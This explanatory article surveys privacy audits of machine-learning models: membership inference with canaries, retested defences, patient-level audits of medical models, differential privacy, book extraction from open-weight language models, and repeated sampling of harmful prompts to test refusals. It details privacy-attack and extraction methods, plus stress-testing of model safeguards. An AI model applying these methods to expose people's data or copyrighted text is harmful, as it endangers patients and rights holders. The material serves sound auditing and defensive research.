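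Few auditors can train 20,000 models, but estimating a reliable rate for one record requires thousands. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a thousand models trained without the record produce only one false alarm on average. Aerni and colleagues needed fewer models because they pooled guesses over 500 canaries, which are records planted in the training data to stand in for the most exposed real ones. They trained 64 models and put each canary in half of them, which gave 16,000 guesses about canaries missing from a model's training data, enough to expect about 16 false alarms.

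Pooling averages over records, so the result depends on which 500 the auditor chooses. With 500 random images, the true-positive rate would be about 4% again. With the 500 most exposed real images, it was 63%, lower than for the single most exposed image because most of the 500 are much safer than that one. But 500 images with randomly chosen wrong labels came close to the result for the most exposed image.

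Wrong labels work well because they make the two sets of models easy to tell apart. If the canary is a cat labelled "truck", a model that memorised it will give "truck" a high probability, while a model trained without it will probably favour "cat". Random labels also follow no pattern, so learning one canary doesn't help a model with the others. If the auditor instead planted 500 pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would be less exposed.

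### Five defences retested

Aerni and colleagues used canaries to retest five defences that offer no formal guarantee:

- HAMP scrambles the confidence values that a model reports but keeps the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops training from pushing the loss on training examples below a set level.
- SELENA trains a final model to imitate other models, using for each record only those that never trained on it.
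- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains the final model on synthetic images only.
- Self-supervised learning (SSL) learns most of what it needs from images without labels. The researchers tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

The table gives true-positive rates at 0.1% false positives.

| Defence | LiRA on random images | Adapted attack on canaries | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88% |
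| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 89% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88% |
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 4.8% | 63.2% | 92% |
| None | 13.4% | 100% | 95% |

The rates for the five defences rose between sevenfold and 55-fold, and their ranking changed. DFKD looked the most private of the five on random images but was second worst on canaries. Some earlier work had visually compared the synthetic images with the real ones to argue that such methods protect privacy.

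For HAMP and SSL, part of the increase comes from a stronger attack. HAMP hides the confidence values that LiRA needs, so the researchers checked only whether the model classified 18 altered copies of each image correctly. But they used ordinary LiRA on RelaxLoss and DFKD in both tests, so the entire increase for those two comes from testing exposed records instead of random ones.

The right canary depends on the defence. SSL mostly ignores labels, so the researchers planted unusual pictures from another dataset. Against SELENA, mislabelled images gave a rate of only 13.8%, but this rose to 52.7% when the researchers gave each one a duplicate that could also enter the training set. When SELENA processes the duplicate, it consults models that may have trained on the mislabelled copy, and these models leak the wrong label. A low canary score can therefore mean that the auditor chose weak canaries,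 and nobody yet has a systematic way to find strong ones for a given defence.

DP-SGD did best at similar accuracy, even though the researchers added so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. Its ε was above 3,000 for the model with 88% accuracy and above 100 million for the model with 91%. But at 92% accuracy, it too exposed most canaries. Feldman proved in 2020 that when data contain many rare cases, a model may have to memorise some of them to classify similar cases as accurately as possible. Protecting the most exposed records may therefore reduce accuracy on unusual cases. The experiments all used CIFAR-10, so the gaps may be larger or smaller on other data.

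### Biases in the estimates

The usual way of running LiRA makes records look more exposed than they are, according to *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026). In theory, each shadow model trains on a fresh sample from the population, but in practice the samples all come from one pool and overlap, so the models are too similar and their scores vary too little. Drawing N records from a pool of N₊ multiplies the variance by about 1 − N/N₊. When each model trains on half the pool, as is common, this halves the variance and makes it easier to separate the scores of models trained with a record from those of models trained without it. A record with a true AUC of 0.84 would appear to have one of 0.92.

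In tests on medical images and census records, the overestimate grew as the samples took up more of the pool. Dividing the variance by 1 − N/N₊ reduced the error. On the census records, this overcorrected when the samples were large, probably because some of the variation comes from the training process, which the overlap doesn't affect.

The 20,000 CIFAR-10 models were also each trained on half of one pool, so the bias affects them too, but it can't explain the main result. If the most exposed image's scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread, a true-positive rate of 99.9% at 0.1% false positives means that the distributions' means are about 6.2 standard deviations apart. Doubling the variance reduces the distance to about 4.4 standard deviations, which still gives a true-positive rate of about 90% at the same false-positive rate.

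Jälkö and colleagues identify another problem with tests that pool many records. A single threshold can produce 0.1% false positives overall but far more for some records than for others. In their experiments, pooling overstated the average record's true-positive rate. They correct this by rescaling each record's scores, using the mean and standard deviation from models that didn't train on it, so that one threshold gives every record the same false-positive rate. With 64 models, this method came close to the result from 4,096 models.

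The canary results also rely on pooled scores. The CIFAR-10 comparison provides a check for undefended models, because the pooled canary result there closely matched the result for the most exposed image scored with its own threshold. Jälkö and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative, a separate AUC for each record, which a 2026 audit of medical models used. This measure can miss rare leaks.

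### One training set or many

In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) object to averaging a record's risk score over many datasets, which happens when every model trains on a different sample. A developer releases a model trained on one dataset, and a record can be an outlier in that dataset but ordinary in most others. The researchers therefore kept the rest of the dataset fixed, replaced the target record in half of the runs, and otherwise varied only the models' random starting weights.

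One test used 1,000 census records and Synthpop, a program that generates synthetic data. A record counted as high-risk if its AUC was above 0.8 with the dataset fixed. The usual method classified 94% of these high-risk records as low-risk. For an image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it missed 40% of high-risk images by AUC and 67% by true-positive rate. These percentages depend on the cut-off, since a record with an AUC of 0.81 with the dataset fixed and 0.79 under the usual method counts as missed. In the Synthpop test, the two AUCs typically differed by 0.07, but they differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of records and by as much as 0.26.

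The 99.9% for the most exposed CIFAR-10 image is also an average over random halves of the data, but it is so high that the image must be exposed in practically every half. An image with a moderate average might be highly exposed in some halves and safe in others.

The two criticisms conflict, because Jälkö and colleagues want the estimate to include all the variation between datasets and Guépin and colleagues want to remove it. Including it suits a developer choosing a training method, who needs to know how much risk the method poses to a record across the datasets it might be used on. Removing it suits someone whose record was used to train a released model, since only the dataset behind that model matters to them.

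### Unstable lists and steadier rankings

Repeating an audit can also change which records look most exposed. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues ran the whole attack 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, about half of the images flagged in either of any two runs were flagged in both. Only 367 of the 4,833 flagged images, or 7.6%, were flagged in all 12 runs.

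Agreement among all 12 runs is a strict test, because a single run can remove an image from the common list. The full ranking of 50,000 images was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Images that were in the top 1% in some runs but missed it in another were still in that other run's top 6% about 90% of the time. An auditor who wants to protect the most exposed 1% should therefore protect a wider band or combine several runs.

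The same study found that standard techniques against overfitting, which is when a model learns its training examples too closely, cut LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut it to 0.5%, and test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. But these rates cover the whole dataset, so they don't show that the most exposed records are safe. DFKD scored 1.3% on a test of that kind but exposed 72.2% of canaries.

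Jebreel and colleagues also criticise tests in which half of the candidates are members, because real attackers usually face far more non-members. If 1% of candidates are members, an attack with a 4% true-positive rate and 0.1% false positives is right about only 29% of the records it flags. Having so few members weakens the evidence that a typical flagged record is a member much more than it does for the most exposed record. With a true-positive rate of 99.9% and the same false-positive rate, the attack would be right 91% of the time.

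### Whether membership inference threatens anyone

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference attacks are a weak privacy threat under realistic conditions. In their view, a real threat requires training data that can reveal something sensitive and a model that is accurate enough to deploy and not overfitted. The attack must also not require excessive resources, and when 10% of the candidate records were in the training data, at least 95% of the records it flags must have been. None of the 13 attacks they reviewed met all the conditions, and only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset met the 95% requirement.

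The reviewers also describe a "membership paradox". If the training data cover a whole population, everyone already knows who the members are, but if they cover only part of it, several people may match what the attacker knows, so a person can plausibly deny whatever the attacker infers about them. The reviewers conclude that defences such as differential privacy may reduce accuracy for little benefit, which could be harmful in fields such as rare-disease diagnosis.

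The paradox is strongest when the attacker wants to learn some further fact, such as a person's income, and weaker when the secret is whether the person is in the data at all, as in the medical study that Gaucher and colleagues describe. The reviewers accept that merely being in the data of an addiction treatment programme, for example, can be sensitive.

The reviewers' cost condition matters less for an audit than for an attack. An outsider may lack the resources to train LiRA's shadow models, but a developer who has them can learn which records the model has memorised. An attack can also meet the 95% requirement on a single record. If 10% of records are members, as the reviewers assume, an attacker who flagged the most exposed CIFAR-10 image would be right 99% of the time. The review gives good reason not to read an attack's success rate as the probability of real harm, but much weaker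 reason to stop using attacks to find the records most at risk.

### Estimates without retraining

Training hundreds of shadow models is prohibitively expensive for large models. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate each record's exposure from a single trained model. They start with linear regression, where they can calculate how much the model's loss on a record would rise if the record had been left out. To a first approximation, the expected rise is

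2e²h / (n − p),

where n is the number of records, p is the number of features, e is the record's distance from the true relationship, and h measures how unusual its features are. A record is most exposed when it is both unusual and hard to predict. The risk to any one record also shrinks as the dataset grows. For neural networks, the researchers apply a similar formula to the last layer, which is usually linear.

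They used LiRA with 200 shadow models to identify the 1% most exposed records, then counted how many of these their method ranked in its top 5%. Random selection would find 5% of them. On CIFAR-10 the method found 63%, compared with 54% for choosing the records with the highest training loss. At that rate, a shortlist of 1,250 of the 25,000 training images would contain about 157 of the 250 most exposed. The method found 90% for images of blood cells but only 29% for a small language model trained to classify film reviews. In one of the eight tests, on a larger language model with only its last layer retrained, it did slightly worse than choosing records by training loss.

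Scoring every record this way is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 shadow models. But the resulting shortlist misses more than a third of the most exposed images, so it can't show that everyone left off it is safe. It is better suited to choosing records for a full audit or finding patterns to use in canaries.

The ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data is an indicator that takes even less computation. Jebreel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between this ratio and LiRA's success across 41 model configurations. But the ratio is a single number for the whole model, so it can't identify the exposed records.

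Deleting the records on a shortlist doesn't solve the problem either. Dorseuil and colleagues warn that deletion often exposes other records that were safer before. Carlini and colleagues named this the "privacy onion effect".

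## Privacy audits of medical models and language models

Hospital datasets often hold several records from the same person, so a score for each record doesn't directly give a patient's risk. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the first audits to score patients rather than records. The audit used membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a person's data was used to train a model. These attacks reveal most when everyone in the training data had the same disease. For example, anyone whose data trained a model that predicts the success of cancer immunotherapy has had cancer.

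### Scoring each patient

The audit covered seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. They range in size from 16,523 skin photographs to 418,007 emergency-department records. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so a model's training data included either all of a patient's records or none. In early trials they had split the data by record instead, which underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

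As in the likelihood-ratio attack, each record then has two sets of confidence scores on the log(p/(1 − p)) scale, one from the models that trained on it and one from the models that didn't. If both sets follow normal distributions, the record's AUC is

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where μ and σ are each set's mean and standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

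A hypothetical patient has two chest X-rays. The first looks ordinary, and its mean score is 2.1 when the patient is in the training data and 2.0 when they are not, which correspond to 89% and 88% confidence. The second shows a rare finding, and its mean scores are 3.0 and −0.5, which correspond to 95% and 38% confidence. If every standard deviation is 1, the ordinary X-ray has an AUC of Φ(0.1/√2) = 0.53 and the rare one has an AUC of Φ(3.5/√2) = 0.99.

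Knolle and colleagues score this patient at 0.99, the higher of the two records' scores, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data. Averaging the two scores would give 0.76.

With 100 models on each side, the standard error of a record's AUC is about 0.04 near 0.5 and under 0.02 near 0.95. Chance can therefore make an ordinary record look slightly exposed, but it can't produce an AUC of 0.95.

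### Exposed patients behind an average close to guessing

In all seven datasets, the aggregate AUC was not much better than guessing, yet a small number of patients were highly exposed. The true-positive rate didn't reveal them either, even at a false-positive rate of one per 10,000 non-members, because it also averages over all records.

The number of exposed patients depended heavily on the model. On the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues counted how many patients had an AUC of 0.95 or more:

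| Model | Share of patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64-pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128-pixel images | 1 in 10 |

In a dataset of this size, that is an increase from none to roughly 1,600. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so the researchers counted each photograph as a separate person.

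The researchers attribute the increase to model capacity, but the largest jump, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, came from giving the same type of transformer more detailed images. They also tuned the training settings once and reused them for every model, so some of the larger models may have memorised more than they would have with settings tuned for them. On the skin photographs, diagnostic performance improved greatly as exposure rose. Exposure also rose with model size on one of the chest X-ray datasets, but there the transformers diagnosed less accurately than the convolutional networks while putting patients at more risk.

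If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an attacker who accepts a 0.1% false positive rate would identify a patient whose record has an AUC of 0.95 only about 22% of the time. The attacker would also need to know what threshold to use for that record, which usually requires training or obtaining comparable models.

That requirement has become easier to meet. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models with a newer method that needs only one comparison model, which they took from the same software library. The attack ran on an ordinary computer and reached aggregate AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. But the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may have succeeded partly because the hospitals' images differed. The researchers argue that a real attacker would often benefit from such differences too.

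A real attacker may also have only part of a record. For the emergency-department data, the researchers blanked out all but 20 of the 64 features, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For the electrocardiograms, they kept one of the 12 signals. Attacks generally became weaker in both cases, but attack AUCs were still high for some patients.

### The highest score or the combined evidence

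Taking each patient's highest score tends to give higher scores to patients with many records, because each extra record is another chance for a high estimate. The mammography dataset averages 18 or 19 images per patient. If 18 images all had a true AUC of 0.5 and independent errors, the highest estimate would typically be about 0.57.

Askari and Golnari (2026) measured this effect in a follow-up audit, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, published in November. They trained 200 small classifiers to diagnose chest X-rays from the output of existing image models, which they left unchanged. When they assigned membership at random, so that there was nothing to detect, 1% of patients still scored above 0.606. In the real audit, the number of X-rays per patient explained 19% to 33% of the variation in patients' scores. That fell to 4% or less in most cases when they used the mean of a patient's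 records or picked one record at random.

The highest score therefore exaggerates the importance of having many records, but some patients really are exposed. In one configuration on a second X-ray dataset, the aggregate AUC was 0.618, but 1.1% of patients, or about 115 people, scored 0.9 or more, which is higher than chance produces.

For some patients, the highest score for any single record may instead understate the risk, because an attacker who holds several records can combine them. Suppose a patient has 25 clinical notes, each with an AUC of 0.60. If the notes give independent evidence, the AUC for all 25 together is Φ(5 × 0.253), or about 0.90. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found a similar gain in attacks on ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes. A simple attack that used only the model's loss had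 an AUC of 0.662 for single notes and 0.915 for patients. A stronger attack had AUCs of 0.900 and 0.992. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) also found that averaging over a patient's records leaked more than averaging over a single hospital admission.

A person-level audit should report each person's highest score, to identify people with one unusual record, and a combined score, to identify people whose many ordinary records add up to a high risk. It should also report the number of records behind each score.

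### Who is among the most exposed 1%

For four of the datasets, Knolle and colleagues compared the most exposed 1% of records with the full dataset. In the emergency-department data, records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more frequent among the most exposed. Records from Black patients were 31% more frequent, and records from cancer patients were 18% more frequent.

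If the most exposed group contains 1% of all records, then by these figures it contains about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records and about 1.3% of Black patients' records. Because almost 98% of Medicaid patients' records are outside the group, comparing average exposure by type of insurance could easily miss the difference. Protecting only Medicaid patients would also leave out many exposed people.

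The differences were much larger for some medical traits. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, and images of extremely dense breasts were about 8.5 times as common. The models learned to predict breast density and had no labels for tumours, so the suspicious images probably stood out because of how they looked.

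Small groups generally had the largest excess, but the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate. The researchers acknowledge that differences in breast density probably confound their comparison of racial groups in the mammography data. More generally, they examined one trait at a time, so they can't separate the effect of insurance from that of age, illness or number of visits. Their significance tests treat records as independent, although many come from the same patient, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

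In Askari and Golnari's audit, exposed patients tended to have several findings, rare findings, or images unlike anyone else's. In the first X-ray dataset, exposure had almost no relation to how easily a patient's sex, race or age could be inferred from the image data. In the second, the only clear relation was that patients whose age was easier to infer were slightly less exposed. Removing most of the demographic information that a simple model could extract left the aggregate AUC almost unchanged, at 0.913 compared with 0.907 in the most exposed configuration. The removal did narrow the gap between age groups in how often the classifier labeled ill patients as healthy.

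This is consistent with the finding about Medicaid and Black patients, because a patient whose race is easy to classify doesn't necessarily belong to a group with more unusual records. But unusual features explained at most 30% of the variation in exposure, so an auditor can't reliably predict a patient's exposure from their file and has to measure it.

The attack can also be less effective for some groups. Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, found that standard attacks underestimate leaks from sensitive subgroups in data on law students, bank customers and criminal defendants. Their improved version compares each person with non-members from the same subgroup instead of with the whole population.

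### Why models memorise rare cases

*Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) observed that models tend to overfit minority groups, which makes them less accurate for these groups and more likely to leak information about them. Feldman's long-tail theory, from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), explains why a model may still need to memorise rare cases. A training method memorises an example's label if models trained with the example usually predict that label, while models trained without it usually don't.

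Suppose a dataset contains one photograph of an unusual form of a skin disease. During training, nothing distinguishes it from a labelling error. If it is an error, memorising it does little harm, because it affects only photographs that look very similar. If it is genuine, memorising it lets the model recognise the next patient with that form of the disease. Real datasets contain many different rare cases, which can affect overall accuracy together even though each one hardly matters alone. If 5% of future patients have conditions that each appear only once in the training data, a model that ignores single examples could lose up to five percentage points of accuracy.

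Knolle and colleagues see their results as support for this theory and conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. But the theory doesn't imply that all the memorisation in a given model is useful. In Askari and Golnari's most exposed configuration, 59.6% of patients had an AUC of 0.9 or more. Replacing the classifier with a simpler, linear one cut that share to 1.4% without reducing average diagnostic performance. Training the original classifier for five passes through the data instead of 30 had a similar effect. Most of the exposure in that configuration therefore had no measurable benefit, although the average could hide a loss on the rarest conditions.

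Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, found that deleting the most exposed records exposes others. They scored all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images using 200,000 models, then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the rest. Before the removal, the attack identified 1.5% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but only 0.1% when counting just the 45,000 images that would remain. After retraining, the rate for those 45,000 images was 0.6%, whereas it would have stayed at 0.1% if exposure were a fixed property of each image.

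Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Noise was negligible, since two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset wasn't the cause either, since removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect. The most likely explanation is that an image is unusual only in comparison with others. If a dataset has three photographs of boats on land and an auditor deletes the two strangest, the third has no similar images left and may become an outlier.

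The people whom an audit identifies as exposed may well be those who most want their data removed. Deleting their data and retraining the model could raise the risk for people whom the same audit rated as safe. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, similarly notes that an audit finds only the first layer of exposed records. The developer has to repeat the audit after each substantial deletion.

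### Protecting patients as well as records

Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits every record's influence on the model, however unusual the record is. Knolle and colleagues trained models with several levels of this protection on the electrocardiograms and mammograms, and patients' exposure fell as the protection became stronger. Even at the strongest level, ε = 1, some patients had AUCs above the limit the guarantee implies.

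The guarantee still held, because it covered only single records and these patients had contributed several. With δ = 0, removing one record can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing a patient's k records one after another can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). The patient's effective ε is therefore k times the stated one.

The corresponding limit on the AUC is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). With ε = 1, it is 0.73 for a patient with one record and 0.95 for a patient with three. With 18 records the limit is practically 1, so the guarantee no longer protects the patient. Knolle and colleagues calculated a tighter limit for their training method, but the same reasoning applies. Some of the excess may also be noise, since each patient's score is the highest of several estimates.

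In each training step, patient-level differential privacy caps the combined influence of all of a patient's records instead of capping each one separately. Knolle and colleagues recommend this approach but trained only with the record-level version, so their experiments don't show how much the patient-level version would reduce accuracy. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy of any kind.

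Differential privacy probably reduces accuracy mostly for rare cases. It prevents a model from relying heavily on any one record, and under the long-tail theory the model may have only one record of such a case to learn from. Knolle and colleagues cite recent research in which strong protection reduced performance only slightly, but overall performance is an average. If 1% of patients have a rare condition and accuracy for them falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Askari and Golnari cite earlier findings that private training can preserve or erode fairness. A developer who uses differential privacy should therefore report accuracy for each condition and group, with and without the protection.

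Another option is to let people choose how much protection they want. Individual differential privacy gives each contributor their own privacy budget, ε. In *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in a common way of doing this. The method protects people with strict budgets by drawing their records less often for the random batch used at each training step. To keep the average batch size the same, it has to draw everyone else's records more often.

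The method adjusts the noise so that each person's stated guarantee still holds. But each pair of ε and δ values is only one point on a curve that describes the full protection, and two training runs that share this point can differ elsewhere on the curve. Kaiser and colleagues calculated that, for someone with ε = 8, the largest possible gap between an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates ranged from 15 to 40 percentage points, depending on what other people chose.

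An attacker can exploit this by assigning very strict privacy budgets to everyone except the target, or by organising a group of contributors to choose them. The attacks worked against 62% of targeted individuals without breaking anyone's stated guarantee. The researchers used an unusually small δ to make the effect easier to measure, so it may be weaker in ordinary use. They propose adding a third number to each person's guarantee that caps the extra risk other people's choices can create. The problem was about ten times smaller with a method that limits how much each record can influence a training step, rather than how often training uses it.

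### Language models that developers train only once

The closest thing to a retraining audit of a large language model is *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues. They trained more than 4,000 smaller models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each. They attacked these models with LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, using 128 comparison models.

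When models were trained with one pass through an amount of text suited to their size, as is common in practice, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. The attack was stronger when text was repeated. Its AUC was 0.744 on a model trained twice on half of its usual text, compared with 0.620 on one trained once on all of it. When the amount of text was fixed, larger models leaked more.

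The scores for single texts were unstable. For many texts, the attack recognised a member only about half the time, and its success rate varied by 14 percentage points on average (one standard deviation) between training runs. Longer texts and those that the model saw late in training tended to be more vulnerable to the attack. Even of the 1,000 texts (out of about 14 million) that the attack most strongly identified as members, only 713 were.

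A text can be detectable as training data without being recoverable. Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the 713 members could be extracted by getting the model to reproduce them. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50 exactly. The highest probability for any text was about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it.

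These results are reassuring for models trained once on web text, but less so for models trained many times on a small hospital dataset. Later training also doesn't necessarily erase what a model has memorised. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that Meditron-7B, a medical language model, still reproduced about 70% of the passages it had memorised after further training on other tasks. Those passages came from clinical guidelines and research abstracts, not from patients' files.

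### Tests for models of health records

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, developed six tests that need only one trained model. The tests are for models that learn from sequences of medical codes, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and predict which codes come next. The team tried them on EHRMamba2, which they chose partly because its training data, from the hospital database MIMIC-IV, are available to researchers.

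In one test, the researchers gave the model the start of a patient's record, without any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and had it generate hundreds of continuations. They flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them. With only basic information such as age, the model revealed no sensitive diagnoses. With the first 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions, and 72% of those patients had one.

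Many of these predictions may be ordinary medical inference. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. But it also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little more than a history of falls, which was harder to explain. A second test therefore changed only the patient's age. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the model may be recalling one person, but if it holds at similar ages, the model has probably learned a general pattern. Predictions were consistent at similar ages in the two cases that the researchers describe in detail, for hepatitis C and alcohol abuse.

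This test changes the prompt but not the training data, so it can't establish that a patient's own record caused the prediction. The developer would have to train another model without that record to find out. This is feasible for a few flagged patients, even if it would take too much compute for all of them.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also ran a membership test on 10,000 patient records and found no significant difference between those inside and outside the training data. But that result is an aggregate, and Knolle and colleagues found that some patients were highly exposed despite similar aggregate results. Tonekaboni and colleagues also call for testing individuals, and they separately examined patients with diagnoses that appear only once in the data. For two of these diagnoses, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, the model was likely to generate codes from a sensitive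 category. But both diagnoses already imply such a category, so the model may not have revealed anything new.

### Whole books behind an average of 0.6%

Extraction can be just as concentrated as membership risk. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. For each passage of 100 tokens, they gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability of the exact next 50:

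p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of the correct next token. This needs only one pass through the model and no repeated sampling. The product shrinks quickly, so that even a model with 90% confidence in every token would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation until they reached the end of the book.

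Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The contrast with *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta, was extreme:

| Chance of reproducing a passage exactly | Share of *Harry Potter* covered | Share of *Sandman Slim* covered |
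|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| At least 10% | 75.4% | 0.28% |
| At least 50% | 43.3% | 0.12% |

The model also generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel when given only the first few words of the opening chapter.

If all the books were equally long, an average of 0.6% could mean that the model had memorised 0.6% of every book, or all of 1,200 books and nothing else. A larger random sample wouldn't easily show which, because even 10,000 random passages would include an average of only 0.05 from any particular book, and most books wouldn't appear at all. Cooper and colleagues found the memorised books only because they tested complete books and deliberately included popular ones. Because of that selection, their 200 books can't be used to estimate how many of the 200,000 the model has memorised.

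Two checks make it unlikely that the models were predicting passages they hadn't memorized. Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only widely copied passages from one of the books, such as verses from the King James Bible. On books published after the Llama models' training, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations. The 0.1% threshold may be too strict, because in later work that Cooper and colleagues describe, a more systematic search could often produce a nearly exact copy of such a passage in a single attempt.

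The books most at risk are probably those that other sources quote or copy most often. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in medical data, where unusual records are the most exposed. Removing duplicates from the training data might therefore protect a famous novel, but would do little for a patient with a rare disease. An auditor who tests only unusual records, or only frequently copied ones, could miss the other kind of exposure.

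### From documents to people

Most tests of language models score documents or passages. A person can be at risk even if every document about them scores low, because evidence from many documents can add up, as it did for the patients in the ClinicalBERT notes. Combining that evidence requires knowing which documents concern the same person. Hospitals have patient numbers for this, but text from the web usually has no equivalent. Without such identifiers, Knolle and colleagues recommend reporting results by record, which is more informative than an aggregate but may still understate a person's risk.

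A single document, such as a court judgment or news article, may also describe several people. Much of what a model has learned about someone may come from texts that other people wrote, and deleting everything that person published would leave those texts in place.

Exact matching of 50-token passages misses some privacy leaks and counts some copying that reveals nothing private. A model could reveal a person's diagnosis or telephone number in far fewer than 50 tokens, or in different words from the original. Reproducing 50 tokens of a novel may matter for copyright but not for privacy. An extraction rate therefore doesn't measure the share of people whose private information a model would disclose.

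Planted records, or canaries, can help an audit measure risk to individuals without hundreds of training runs. A developer could invent a few hundred people, write several documents about each, and toss a coin for each person to decide whether the training data includes all of their documents or none. The developer could then measure leakage per person, including any that comes from combining documents, by comparing the trained model's responses about the included and excluded people. The result would apply only to real people whose documents resemble the invented ones, so the developer would need to invent some people with rare traits and others whose details appear in many copies.

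## Experiments that ask the same question thousands of times

To estimate a prompt's query-level risk, a tester usually has to draw many answers to it and measure the share that are harmful, because a harmful answer can take countless forms. By contrast, a tester can directly calculate the chance that a model will reproduce a passage from a book, because only one exact text counts.

### What one answer per prompt leaves out

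Suppose two models take a test of 313 prompts and give one random answer to each. The first model has a query-level risk of 0.1% on every prompt. The second has a risk of 31.3% on one prompt and no risk on the rest. Their average risks are equal, and each will probably get a perfect score, with chances of 73% and 69%. With ten answers per prompt, each model would give about three harmful answers. The first model's harmful answers would usually come from three different prompts, while the second model's would all come from one.

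A single safe answer is also weak evidence that a prompt is safe. At 95% confidence, the chance of an unsafe answer could still be as high as 95% after one safe answer, 3% after 100 in a row and 0.03% after 10,000.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same prompt changes. Four small models answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always give the same answer, 5% to 12% of prompts received more than one label, so some of the changes were noise in the computation or the judging.

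The unstable prompts clustered by subject. For 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared the most common label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the prompt's overall label 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends up to ten samples per prompt to make the label reliable. Ten may be enough to learn how a model usually responds, but they would have a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

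### Ten thousand answers to each question

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of their 313 questions from each of five models, for a total of more than 15 million. Each question is an open request for harmful help, such as writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None contains wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows the share of questions with at least one harmful answer.

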